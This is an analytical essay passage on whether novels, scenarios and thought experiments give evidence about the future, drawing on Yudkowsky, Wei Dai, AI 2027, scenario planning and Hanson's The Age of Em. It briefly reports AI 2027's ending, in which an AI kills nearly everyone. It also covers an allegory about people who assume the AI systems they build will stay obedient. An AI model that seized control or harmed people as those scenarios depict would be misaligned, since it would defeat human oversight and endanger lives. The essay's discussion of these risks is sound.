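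Even as an informal fallacy, generalizing from fictional evidence is hard to define. Almost nobody commits it if it means believing that the film really happened. Yudkowsky admits that people who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. A definition that covered every mention of fiction in an argument about the future would include many people who had made no mistake. One reader asked him whether a writer could cite the novel *Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* to illustrate how an AI's moral rules might fail in conditions that its designer hadn't considered. Such a writer would be explaining a possibility, and could drop the novel without weakening the argument. Another reader worried that so vivid an illustration would raise people's estimates of that particular risk.

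What Yudkowsky criticizes lies between these two. He thinks people treat the events of a film as if they had happened on another planet similar to Earth, and then wonder whether history will repeat itself. Doing so is an error, but his evidence that people do it is the way they talk, so experiments are still needed to show how common it is.

Yudkowsky describes a related error that is easier to recognise. Someone argues that going to the end of the rainbow would reveal a pot of gold, "which just proves my point". The speaker has predicted some evidence and then become more confident, as though it had already been found. A forecaster makes the same error if imagining in detail how a society of copied minds would collapse makes them more confident that it would.

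The word "fallacy" suits the Borg stereotype and the pot of gold, which are both bad inferences, but not the complaints about slanted questions and borrowed imagination. A person who chooses a topic because of a film has spent time on the wrong topic but hasn't yet drawn any conclusion.

### Authors as witnesses

The concession about Vinge leaves some room for fiction as evidence. A reply to *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), a LessWrong post about learning from things that never happened, stated the general principle that fictional evidence is as good as any other "as long as you don't mix up the referents". A film is excellent evidence about what its writer imagined and what its studio thought would sell, but it is evidence about the future only if what the writer imagined tends to match what happens.

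We can measure the evidence from an author's opinion in bits. Suppose a well-informed novelist is twice as likely to depict a development if it is coming as if it isn't. This is a generous assumption, because novelists also have to sell books. The depiction then provides one bit of evidence. That would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 33%, a useful increase, but it would move a 100-bit claim only from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹. Fifty novelists who judged independently and agreed would provide 50 bits, an enormous amount. But novelists read one another and watch the same films, so fifty who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

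In 2022 a LessWrong contributor defended this kind of testimony in a post titled "Where the logical fallacy is not". The contributor argued that people personally check almost nothing of what they know, so it is odd to consider a neighbour's opinion but dismiss a knowledgeable author's merely because a character voices it. A reader replied that if Sherlock Holmes mentions rain on Friday 19 June 1889, a historian's report deserves much more trust than his remark, and added that the day was a Wednesday. The contributor answered that the claim had only ever been about the quality of the author's thinking, not facts of that sort. Readers voted the post down to a score of −12, although its main claim is close to what Yudkowsky allows.

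The two sides were talking about different parts of a novel. Conan Doyle had no reason to check the dates in his Holmes stories against a calendar, so readers have no reason to rely on them. Even a true detail in a novel is a poor basis for belief until something else supports it. Someone who reads *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel about Thomas Cromwell, may come away believing that Cromwell's father was called Walter. That is correct, but novelists are free to invent names, so the reader needs a separate reason to believe it, such as a biography. No such record exists for the future, so a reader who wants to rely on a novelist's forecast has to judge the novelist's reasoning, which, if it is good, could have been published without the plot.

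### Insight without evidence

In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, Wei Dai (2010) accepted that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insights. These are mainly hypotheses that a person had never considered but that deserve a probability too large to ignore. According to the post, several insights that greatly influenced Wei Dai's life came from a single work of fiction from 1992.

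A reasoner who instantly saw everything that follows from what it knows could learn from evidence but would have no use for insights, because it would already have considered every hypothesis. People have limited time and memory, so they miss some hypotheses that insights can supply. A mathematical proof helps them in a similar way. Someone who reads Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers makes no new observation of the world, but learns something they could in principle have worked out alone.

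Yudkowsky's argument about bits is that finding a hypothesis is most of the work and that a film can't do it for you. Wei Dai replies that a story can sometimes suggest the right hypothesis to someone who had overlooked it entirely. The two positions are compatible if the reader then asks how probable the idea would have seemed without the story. Unlike the capsules in *The Matrix*, the idea that people may one day copy minds would still seem plausible, because it is broad and there are reasons for it that don't depend on any plot.

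The test is harder for readers to apply to themselves. One commenter on *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* recalled that *1984* seemed to give him an amazingly useful new perspective when he finished it, but he later decided that the book had mostly made him paranoid. Wei Dai left open whether people can learn to tell insights from distractions. Another commenter thought that in a sane world serious analysis would supply the hypotheses, because "what could happen" is a better question than what would make an entertaining setting. The person he was answering agreed with that ideal, but had already pointed out that most of them would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

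### Klurl and Trapaucius

A commenter in the same discussion praised Yudkowsky's stories for being so obviously ridiculous that readers were unlikely to mistake them for evidence. Another doubted this, arguing that people believe moderately absurd fiction about as readily as anything else. The question came up again when Yudkowsky published a dialogue of about 23,000 words between two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, and told readers to treat it as non-fiction in a fictional frame.

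Trapaucius long ago seeded a planet with self-copying chemicals, and 20,000 years before the story begins he found creatures of flesh there making bows and arrows. Klurl worries that they have since become dangerous. Trapaucius thinks this is absurd, because the creatures can't multiply large numbers and no single one could live long enough to learn to make a nuclear weapon. He says they would obey him anyway, because every living thing accepts correction from its creator. Klurl suggests ways around these limits, such as markets that let workers cooperate on a project none of them understands as a whole. When the two arrive, they find present-day humanity. The dialogue is an allegory about people who feel sure that the AI systems they build will stay obedient.

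One reader accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence. The reader argued that Klurl's suggestions come true in detail only because Yudkowsky already knew Earth's history, and that the ending makes Klurl's reasoning look much better than it was. The reader wrote a parody in which a character only refutes bad arguments that a random-number machine won't show 8,888,888,888. The machine then shows that number, and the character takes the credit. Similarly, a story in which someone prays and wins the lottery would be fictional evidence for prayer, even though prayers and lottery wins both exist.

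A defender replied that Klurl never predicts markets or bombs and says only that Trapaucius has no right to rule them out. Klurl also remarks that one can sometimes do better by saying "I don't know", words that the 2007 essay says an author can't use. The defender added that Klurl's examples are the one part of the dialogue that isn't fictional, since humans did build nuclear weapons. A story is fair if its outcome is typical of life. Hardly anyone would object to a story in which a man fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. The critic answered that readers would still take the coincidences as a sign of Klurl's foresight, and that Yudkowsky could have shown several near misses or chosen another format. The defender accepted that some readers might draw the wrong lesson but thought that any remedy would have lost as much as it gained.

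The defence works against Trapaucius's claims of impossibility, because one real case is enough to refute "no such creature could do this", and human history provides one without the story's help. It works less well on how worried Klurl should have been. As another reader observed, if someone seeded many planets like Earth, very few might ever produce a technological civilisation, and readers can't learn how few from a story set on the one planet they know about. The allegory has a similar gap. Humans disprove the claim that every living thing obeys its creator, but people who trust today's AI systems don't usually make that claim. Another reader pointed out that they argue instead that a particular training method has made a particular system follow instructions, and the behaviour of Trapaucius's creatures has little bearing on whether they are right.

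## Stories as a way to explore possible futures

Many people who defend science fiction agree with Yudkowsky that it is poor evidence of what will happen. They use stories for other purposes, at least four of which don't require the stories to be typical of anything. A story can show that something is possible or raise a consideration nobody had listed. Working one out in detail can expose inconsistent assumptions. A story can also make people notice a moral problem they would have missed in an abstract description.

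### Thought experiments with characters

Philosophers already reason from invented cases in thought experiments, where they test a general principle by describing an imaginary situation and asking what would follow from it or what would be right. In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argued that philosophers who do this use the same mental abilities as writers of science fiction and fantasy. Both imagine the future and how things might have been otherwise. Part of the evidence is that people with damage to one region of the brain have trouble both remembering their own past and imagining themselves on a tropical beach. The same region is involved in making up and following stories.

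The shared abilities make it awkward to reject every invented case in a novel while accepting those in philosophy journals, though they don't show that novelists or philosophers reach true conclusions. In 1990 the philosopher Carol Rovane asked whether a person who divided like an amoeba could identify with both of the resulting people. John Varley's novel *The Ophiuchi Hotline* follows a character who keeps being duplicated and feels guilty about her duplicates' crimes. Both writers explore what copying would do to a person's sense of self, Varley at book length.

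De Smedt and De Cruz think a story's extra length is useful. People usually imagine small changes to reality. They wonder what would have happened if they had bought a house, but not if planes fell upwards. Thinking about the distant future makes people more inventive but vaguer. In one study, undergraduates who had imagined the world in fifty years did more creative work on a later design task than those who had imagined it in five. A good novelist can be both inventive and detailed. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers come home from short campaigns to find that centuries have passed on Earth, and that food prices, sexual customs and the language have changed. The study didn't involve novels, so it supports the claim about imagining the distant future but not the one about novelists.

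### Showing that something is possible

A story can answer someone who says that an idea makes no sense. In Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light*, people move their minds electronically into new bodies. Readers follow this easily, but that doesn't show that anyone could build the machine. Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial Matters* describes space travel in great detail, but in a universe where Aristotle's physics is true and celestial spheres obstruct the route. Hal Clement's task in *Mission of Gravity* was harder because he kept to real physics while working out what could live on a planet with 3 times Earth's gravity at the equator and 700 times at the poles. Readers learn more about what is possible from Clement than from Garfinkle, but only because a physicist could check Clement's assumptions independently of the plot.

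Bostrom and Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because showing that something is possible rules out only a credence of zero. An event can be possible whether its chance is one in ten or one in ten billion. They worry that a reader who has spent three hundred pages with the less likely event will start to treat it like the more likely one. De Smedt and De Cruz themselves cite an experiment that gives some grounds for this worry, in which readers thought they had already known "facts" that the experimenters had invented for a story.

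### Raising a consideration nobody had listed

In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), scientists simulate a world full of conscious people to save money on market research, and one of the scientists discovers that his own world is a simulation too. In 2003 Bostrom, the philosopher who named good-story bias, put forward much the same idea. He used probability theory to argue that either future generations will never run such simulations or we are very likely living in one. De Smedt and De Cruz add that the fiction also explores what the makers of a simulated world would owe the people inside it, a question Bostrom's paper leaves out.

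Miller and Bennett (2008), in *Thinking longer term about technology*, defended using fiction to explore possible futures in public debate. People who assess new technologies like to ask for "science fact, not science fiction", and their plans mostly extend current trends by a few years, whereas novelists change many things at once. According to *Science fiction scenarios and public engagement with science*, a seminar paper on the article, Miller and Bennett wanted to wake people from "technological somnambulism", the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for living through technological change without noticing it or realising that it could go differently. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute had advised forecasters to read science fiction for the technologies and not to think of it as literature. Miller and Bennett thought the characters mattered at least as much as the technologies,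 because characters show how a technology might fit into ordinary life.

They also conceded that such stories would probably have little technical accuracy. This does little to weaken their case, since an inaccurate story can still prompt a good question. Wei Dai's argument for fictional insight relies on the same point.

De Smedt and De Cruz suggest that fiction also helps by making people less impatient for an answer. In an experiment they cite, people who had read fiction were less likely to agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty. But these questionnaire answers don't show that reading fiction helps people think of hypotheses that everyone else has missed.

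Critics can still object to the selection of considerations that stories raise. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), the researcher Shahar Avin noted that authors are under pressure to give an artificial intelligence a body. A robot is easier to film than a computer network, so audiences think about androids more than about algorithms. Avin added that the most popular works get most of the attention, and that nobody holds authors accountable for misleading the public about the future. Adding ten considerations from films to a list may therefore make the list more lopsided.

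### Checking whether assumptions fit together

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. For example, one proposal is that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they have done after earlier waves of automation. Anyone writing a story about this policy has to say which jobs the workers move into, and whether AI will soon be able to do those too.

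The forecasters caught a mistake of their own while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides complied, and much of that technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their views about what governments should do now.

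This use is consistent with the conjunction rule. If writing a story reveals that two assumptions contradict each other, the probability that both are true is zero. If the assumptions turn out to be compatible, the writer learns only that the probability is above zero, and the added details have not raised it. A story can therefore expose a fatal flaw in a plan, but it gives little reason to adopt one. The forecasters agree, and compare a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably reject a builder who has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one.

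The remaining objection is that authors can arrange the world so that the difficulty never comes up. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* describes an anarchist society that works. A standard problem for such a society is that differences in wealth partly result from old injustices that nobody can now untangle. Heinlein's characters hardly face this problem, because their ancestors all arrived recently, as convicts, on an equal footing. In Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao*, a ruler's adviser turns peaceful farmers into warriors, engineers and merchants by teaching each group a specially designed language. De Smedt and De Cruz observe that Vance includes almost no examples of these languages, so the detail is missing where the idea most needs testing. The forecasters warn of the same problem in their own method, since writers can become more confident while still confused about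 the parts they glossed over.

One recommended test of a scenario is to ask whether everyone in it is already doing what best serves their own interests, given what everyone else is doing. This catches stories that work only because a rival government ignores its incentives. One reader replied that real leaders also act out of ego or on a whim. Hanson's list of biases in fiction supports this point, since it includes characters who act too consistently on their motives.

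### Making a moral problem visible

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should flip the switch. An episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* poses a similar problem at greater length. Enemy ships find the last human fleet every 33 minutes, however far it jumps, and its leaders suspect that a passenger ship is giving away its position. They destroy the ship, which had 1,345 people aboard, and the pursuit stops, saving 47,973 lives. The president then keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk. De Smedt and De Cruz think that viewers, because they have become absorbed in the story, understand what such a decision involves much better than readers of the trolley problem do.

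But the network and the writers had also adjusted the problem that the episode's viewers saw. In the original script, the pilots saw passengers inside the ship before they fired. The network objected, and the finished episode showed only ambiguous movement behind the portholes, which left open whether the ship was empty. The writers also decided that the leaders' suspicion was correct. If the attacks had continued, the same decision on the same evidence would have looked like a massacre.

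*Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction, Philosophy, and the Nutritional Content* (De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel 2020) is a story that introduces the collection *Philosophy Through Science Fiction Stories*. In it, characters named after the three philosophers argue about fiction in a hotel bar. Johan thinks fiction decorates an argument the way a paper umbrella decorates a cocktail. Helen thinks people need stories because they are bad at working out what an abstract idea implies. Her example is mind uploading, which would also let people rewrite their own values. She thinks Greg Egan's novels *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* reveal consequences of it that a reader would otherwise miss. Eric goes further and says the real thinking takes place in the examples. He argues that "all men are created equal" is an empty slogan until someone decides whether it forbids slavery or gives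 women the vote.

Johan's best reply cites a psychological study suggesting that American liberals are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if that person is called Chip Ellsworth III than if he is called Tyrone Payton, and that the reverse is true of conservatives. A novel contains thousands of such details. Johan adds that an author can cheat by giving one side bad arguments or by writing its spokesman out of the story. Eric has just vanished from the bar when Johan makes this point, and Johan disappears soon afterwards. The real De Smedt doesn't share his character's opinions.

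Removing the details from a story wouldn't make people's judgements reliable either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers judged bare trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. Schwitzgebel told De Cruz in an interview that people sometimes need emotion to answer a moral question and sometimes should put it aside, but neither he nor anyone else has a rule for telling when to do each.

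Critics of fictional evidence have little reason to object to stories that explore whether something would be wrong if it happened. The likelihood that someone will torment a copied mind that can suffer affects how much effort people should spend on preventing it, but not whether it would be wrong. A reader who correctly learns from a novel that some harm would be ten times as bad as they had thought should care about it ten times as much. If the novel also makes the harm feel ten times as likely, the reader will care a hundred times as much.

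### Scenario planning

People who distrust a single vivid story can write several conflicting ones. In scenario planning, an organisation picks a few uncertainties that matter to its decisions, writes a contrasting story for each way they might turn out, and checks its plans against all of the stories. The planners want to widen their expectations and find plans that would work tolerably well whatever happens, rather than pick the likeliest story. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five futures, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The researchers chose them partly for their diversity, so that policymakers could test policies against very different conditions.

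This answers much of Yudkowsky's complaint about novelists, who have to commit themselves to one course of events, but planners still need probabilities. Suppose that preparing for one of the five futures would cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if that future arrived. The preparation is worth its cost only if the future's probability is above 5%, and the planners can't learn from the story whether it is. They do have an advantage over the novelist, because a good preparation usually works for a whole class of futures, such as any in which unemployment rises quickly. They therefore need the probability of the class, not that of the much less likely story that illustrates it.

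A set of scenarios also reflects its writers' taste. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that planners can reason through each strategy when they have only a few scenarios, but need more complicated methods when they have many. Someone therefore has to choose which few to include, and readers can mistake five stories by one team for the full range of possibilities when they cover only those the team found interesting.

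Beard and Hobson suggest that such tastes may be very old. Stories of a great flood go back more than four thousand years, and in the usual version a single disaster punishes humanity for its failings while one man with advance warning survives in a boat. They see the same pattern in present-day speculation about a hastily built AI that wipes people out, and in hopes of sitting out a nuclear winter in a bunker. A story could instead describe slow damage that is nobody's fault, or survival through broad preparation for many dangers, but they admit that "these are not such good stories". This is close to Bostrom's argument, and it applies to professional scenario writers as well as to film studios. Beard and Hobson add that the resemblance doesn't show that any of the modern fears is mistaken.

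### Why forecasters wrote AI 2027 as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to forecast AI through a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar but less detailed scenario in 2021. The new one is told in dated episodes starting in mid-2025. Boxes in the text explain technical ideas, a panel of statistics changes as the reader scrolls, and long supplements give the reasoning behind the numbers. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, humanity slows down and keeps control. In the other, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and robots scan the victims' brains to store copies.

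*AI 2027* has a different purpose from scenario planning. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy, and that they chose one detailed path because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They compare the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are worth playing even though no one can predict the war. Filling in the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had overlooked. The detail also let other people check their predictions later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

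The first ending of the scenario AI 2027 was written one period at a time, without aiming for a particular outcome, then scrapped and written again the same way. The hopeful ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That is closer to plotting than to forecasting, since an author who knows where the story must end will look for events that lead there.

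Communication was another motive. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he hoped the scenario would make the group's short timeline "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Critics of fictional evidence can welcome specific disagreement, but they fear the first aim because a story can make a timeline feel plausible whether or not the arguments in the supplements are any good.

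### Objections to the vividness and detail

Some readers took the scenario for a firmer prediction than its authors intended. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a forecast in the headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. When it came out, the group thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. The most likely year is easy to confuse with the median, but a forecaster might give 2027 only a 15% chance and still think it more likely than any other single year. Alexander had said at the launch that the story showed roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that the group saw about one chance in five of things moving at least that quickly. The confusion persisted, and the group added a correction to the website in November 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying How Our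 AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, explained again that they had never been confident about 2027.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, concedes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", which is close to Yudkowsky's joke about the titanium sword and iron crowbar. It also admits that readers can't tell which details the group is confident about, and that describing one future in great detail can make it seem more likely than futures nobody has written. It recommends outside reviewers, more scenarios and footnotes, though footnotes help only the readers who open them.

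Readers can also draw a moral that the authors didn't intend. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. AI 2027's authors had written in a footnote that they hoped none of it would happen. Gyges pointed to an interview in which Vice President JD Vance mentioned having read the scenario. The interview shows that the scenario reached the vice president, but one reader's remarks can't establish what most readers concluded.

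A commenter on *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, also objected that both endings assume only one or two leading AI systems, whereas the commenter expected many to compete. The authors say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they mention rivals a few months behind it. Still, the plot centers on one American company and one Chinese competitor, the kind of small cast that John Cramer thought good storytelling requires. The small cast might also be an accurate forecast, if the cost of computing power keeps the number of leading companies low. Readers can't tell from the scenario itself whether the authors kept the cast small because they expected few leading companies or because it suited the story, so they have to look in the supplements.

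The group has kept using scenarios anyway. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses another long one to recommend a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. To bring in other people's ideas, the group has also offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios and run a role-playing exercise more than thirty times. In each four-hour game, 8 to 14 players act as governments and companies. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports that the results vary a lot, with cyberattacks in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war at the end of a few. But every game begins in April 2027 of the original story, just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. Because the games all start from these fictional events, the share that end in war is not an estimate of the probability of war.

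## Replacing plot with social science: Hanson's The Age of Em

A forecaster can also keep a premise from science fiction and drop the plot. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) started with brain emulations, or "ems", which novelists had written about for decades. Instead of inventing characters and events, he used standard results from physics, economics, psychology and other fields to work out what a society of ems would be like.

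Hanson had wanted to write such a book since the 1990s. In his essay "The Economics of Science Fiction", he said that writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, carefully work out the engineering of starships and virtual reality but often add "laughable economic assumptions". Economists, he said, know more about societies, but when they look more than a few years ahead they stop considering particular technologies and assume that the economy will carry on much as before. He proposed using economists' tools to study the novelists' technologies, and asked whether any publishers were interested.

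The consequences of a technology can be harder to foresee than the technology itself. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *When Science Fiction Meets Social Science*, Robert Heinlein wrote in 1980 that many people had expected the horseless carriage, but he knew of no writer who had foreseen how much it would change the way Americans courted.

### How the method works

Hanson begins with a few assumptions. Engineers can make ems cheaply, copy them and run them at different speeds, but can otherwise change them only slightly, because nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it. Artificial intelligence built in other ways is less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, so there is plenty of work for them. Governments regulate little, so supply and demand set most prices. Hanson chose at least some of these assumptions to get concrete results, rather than because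 they are likely. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he told Andy Fitch that he makes simplifying assumptions for this reason, and compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost.

Hanson can use social science only because he assumes that ems are hard to change. If an em works like a particular person's brain, it should get tired, fall in love and compete for status as that person would, so findings about people should apply to it. Forecasters have much less evidence about how an AI that engineers design from scratch would behave.

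Hanson looks for the settled state of the new era and mostly sets aside the transition to it, which he expects to be harder to understand. For each topic, he applies the simplest widely accepted theory he can find. If we don't fully understand why people do something today, such as swearing, he assumes that they have some reason for it and that ems will do it too. He picks the option that seems clearly the most likely or, if several seem about equally likely, tends to pick the one that is easiest to analyse. He then tries to fit all the results into one consistent picture.

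The method is at its strongest in Hanson's reasoning about distance. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so they hardly notice shorter delays in a conversation. An em running a thousand times faster would notice a delay of a tenth of a millisecond. In that time, light can travel 15 kilometres and back, so such ems could talk naturally only to others within about that distance. A one-hour flight would feel to them like six weeks. He concludes that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and have little interest in other planets.

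Other steps rely on shakier evidence. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* quotes a passage in which Hanson cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. Workers therefore need breaks for about a tenth of the day, with not much more than an hour between them. Hanson infers that employers will design many tasks to take about an hour and will often make a fresh copy of an em for each one. This inference holds only if ems tire as people do and nobody finds a way to switch their tiredness off.

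### The society he describes

In the resulting scenario, billions or perhaps trillions of ems live in a few hot, crowded cities sometime in the next century or so. Most do office work in beautiful virtual surroundings for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Nearly all are copies of about a thousand unusually productive people, and the copies of each person form a clan that advises its members and is legally responsible for them. At any moment, most ems are "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so the era lasts a year or two by the calendar but feels like millennia to ems. Ems are more religious than people today, their society is less democratic, and most of them are glad to exist. Most humans live far from the cities, comfortably retired on their investments in the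 fast-growing em economy.

Hanson expects this picture to disturb readers, and he thinks fiction has left them unprepared for it. He writes in the *Introduction* that historical fiction makes our ancestors look more modern than they were, and that science fiction does the same to our descendants. Foragers, farmers and industrial people have had very different attitudes to slavery, marriage, religion and war. Hanson attributes these changes less to moral progress than to people adapting to new circumstances. If he is right, people in the next era will probably have habits that seem wrong or just weird to us. He thinks few science fiction scenarios are plausible in detail, because their authors designed them "for entertainment, not realism".

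The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed on Econlib, because he had read a lot of fiction from earlier eras and found human nature largely constant. Shakespeare's characters seemed more believable to him than modern ones, and Roman historians made more sense to him than modern historians. But the old books people still read are a biased sample too, since later generations may have kept the ones they could easily understand. Caplan and Hanson may also be talking about different things. A modern reader can find a Roman's jealousy familiar and still find his views on slavery strange. Hanson's claim is plausible, but he didn't measure how much novelists modernise the past.

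### Whether it is still science fiction

Several reviewers thought Hanson had written a kind of science fiction anyway. In another Econlib post, Caplan called it "hard social science fiction", because Hanson tried to respect the known laws of social science as well as those of physics. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the futurist Anders Sandberg wondered whether to class it as economics, futures studies or "science fiction without any characters". Hanson might not mind that last description, since he told Fitch that he usually enjoys a science fiction novel's setting more than its plot, which is often a long chase scene, and that he was happy to provide only a setting.

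The political scientist Henry Farrell went further in the Washington Monthly, arguing that Hanson's project differed little from good science fiction. He agreed that novelists often bend their predictions to suit a story, but many also think through the effects of a trend quite systematically. He valued Hanson's book, like their novels, for widening his sense of what could happen.

Farrell recommended the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi as a rival forecast. In them, emulated minds called gogols are everywhere, and the techniques that create them can also reshape and break them, which produces vast hierarchies of exploitation. Hanson starts from a similar technology but predicts a society organised mainly by markets. Farrell thought Rajaniemi's plots, which are mostly heists, hadn't distorted the society in the novels because they had so little to do with it. He considered this a weakness in the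 novels as fiction but an advantage for anyone using them to think about the future. Still, a novelist can choose a setting because it is striking, even if the plot doesn't need it.

Farrell also doubted that social science could support such specific predictions. He thought Hanson assumed that competition quickly pushes societies towards efficient arrangements, whereas firms often become alike because of politics or because people prefer others who resemble them. In his view, social scientists can identify the forces that limit what is possible but can't predict what will happen.

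In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that nobody can predict the weather months ahead, but people can predict how a lasting change such as carbon emissions will alter the climate. He claimed to predict only the social equivalent of climate. He also asked how Farrell could expect more hierarchy in the future if nobody could know such things, and mentioned that Rajaniemi had liked and endorsed the book.

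Hanson's reply points to a real tension in Farrell's position, but the comparison with climate makes social science look more reliable than it is. Climate scientists have long records and well-tested physics. Hanson has three earlier transitions to learn from, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, and he admits that the patterns in them rest on only a few data points. The political scientist Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* wrote that theorising about the future can look like playing tennis without a net, although he thought social scientists should do more of it.

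Hanson's best precedent for long-range forecasting gives his case little support. He cited the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 tried to describe life a century later. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. For example, Watkins wrongly expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear from English. Alexander thought Watkins made this mistake because he assumed, as Hanson does, that people will abandon whatever is inefficient.

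### A bias towards what is easy to analyse

Rajaniemi and Hanson imagine such different societies with similar technology because they make different assumptions about who has power and how easily minds can be changed. Hanson's choices aren't biased towards good stories, but they are often biased towards futures he can analyse. Lightly regulated markets are easier to model than politics, human minds are easier to predict than redesigned ones, and a settled society is easier to describe than a chaotic transition. Being easier to analyse doesn't make these futures more likely. But because Hanson states the rule he follows, readers can at least see which way it might mislead them.

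Looking only at the settled state can hide risks that build up over time. Hanson hopes that ems will let retired humans keep their wealth, as people today let pensioners keep theirs. Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance of a seizure within a hundred generations would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, in an exchange that Caplan published as *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*.

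An analyst's enthusiasms can also shape a forecast. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, noticed that the book spends several pages on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. Hanson has promoted these markets for years, and Baum suspected that Hanson had built his hopes for a better world into his picture of the ems. Baum also found some of the inferences strained. To support the claim that ems would benefit from crowding into cities, Hanson cited an article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Em cities might be large for similar reasons, but the article doesn't show this.

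Removing the plot also doesn't change how the topic was chosen. Yudkowsky complained that people let scriptwriters decide which questions to ask, and Hanson took his question from a field in which novelists had been writing about uploads since at least the 1950s. Farrell has since extended this criticism to AI in general. According to RealClearBooks' *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026), he and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to 1990s science fiction, and to Vernor Vinge in particular. Hanson's question can still be a good one, but because of its origin he needs independent reasons for expecting ems.

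Hanson's reasons for expecting brain emulations before other human-level AI were weak. Alexander objected that Hanson set aside published surveys of AI researchers, who typically estimated under 50 years, in favour of informal conversations that suggested progress would take centuries. Hanson didn't seem to have questioned neuroscientists about emulation in the same way. AI has since advanced much faster than those conversations implied, while nobody has emulated a human brain. It therefore looks less likely now than in 2016 that emulations will come first.

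### Hundreds of forecasts and the conjunction rule

Sandberg pointed out that the conjunction rule makes detailed scenarios less probable, and Hanson wrote only one, whereas scenario planners write several. Hanson accepts that his scenario is improbable, and puts the chance that everything will happen exactly as he describes at "much less than one in a thousand". But he hopes that his analysis will be useful for many similar futures. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do.

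A book can be almost certain to contain mistakes and still be mostly right. Suppose it makes 200 independent forecasts, each with a 90% chance of being correct if the premises hold. The chance that all are correct is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, but about 180 should be correct. A plot is more fragile because each event usually depends on earlier ones. If the hero never finds the map, the rest of the story doesn't happen. Hanson says his sections rarely depend much on previous ones, and he told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion.

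Hanson therefore wants readers to judge his forecasts one at a time. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked Caplan to accept the premises and score how well each forecast followed from standard academic theory. He then asked Caplan to average the scores and estimate how Hanson would rank among tenured social scientists who had attempted the same task.

Caplan placed Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy. He argued that the whole analysis depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory predicts who they will be. He thought owners would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who obey without complaint. If so, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

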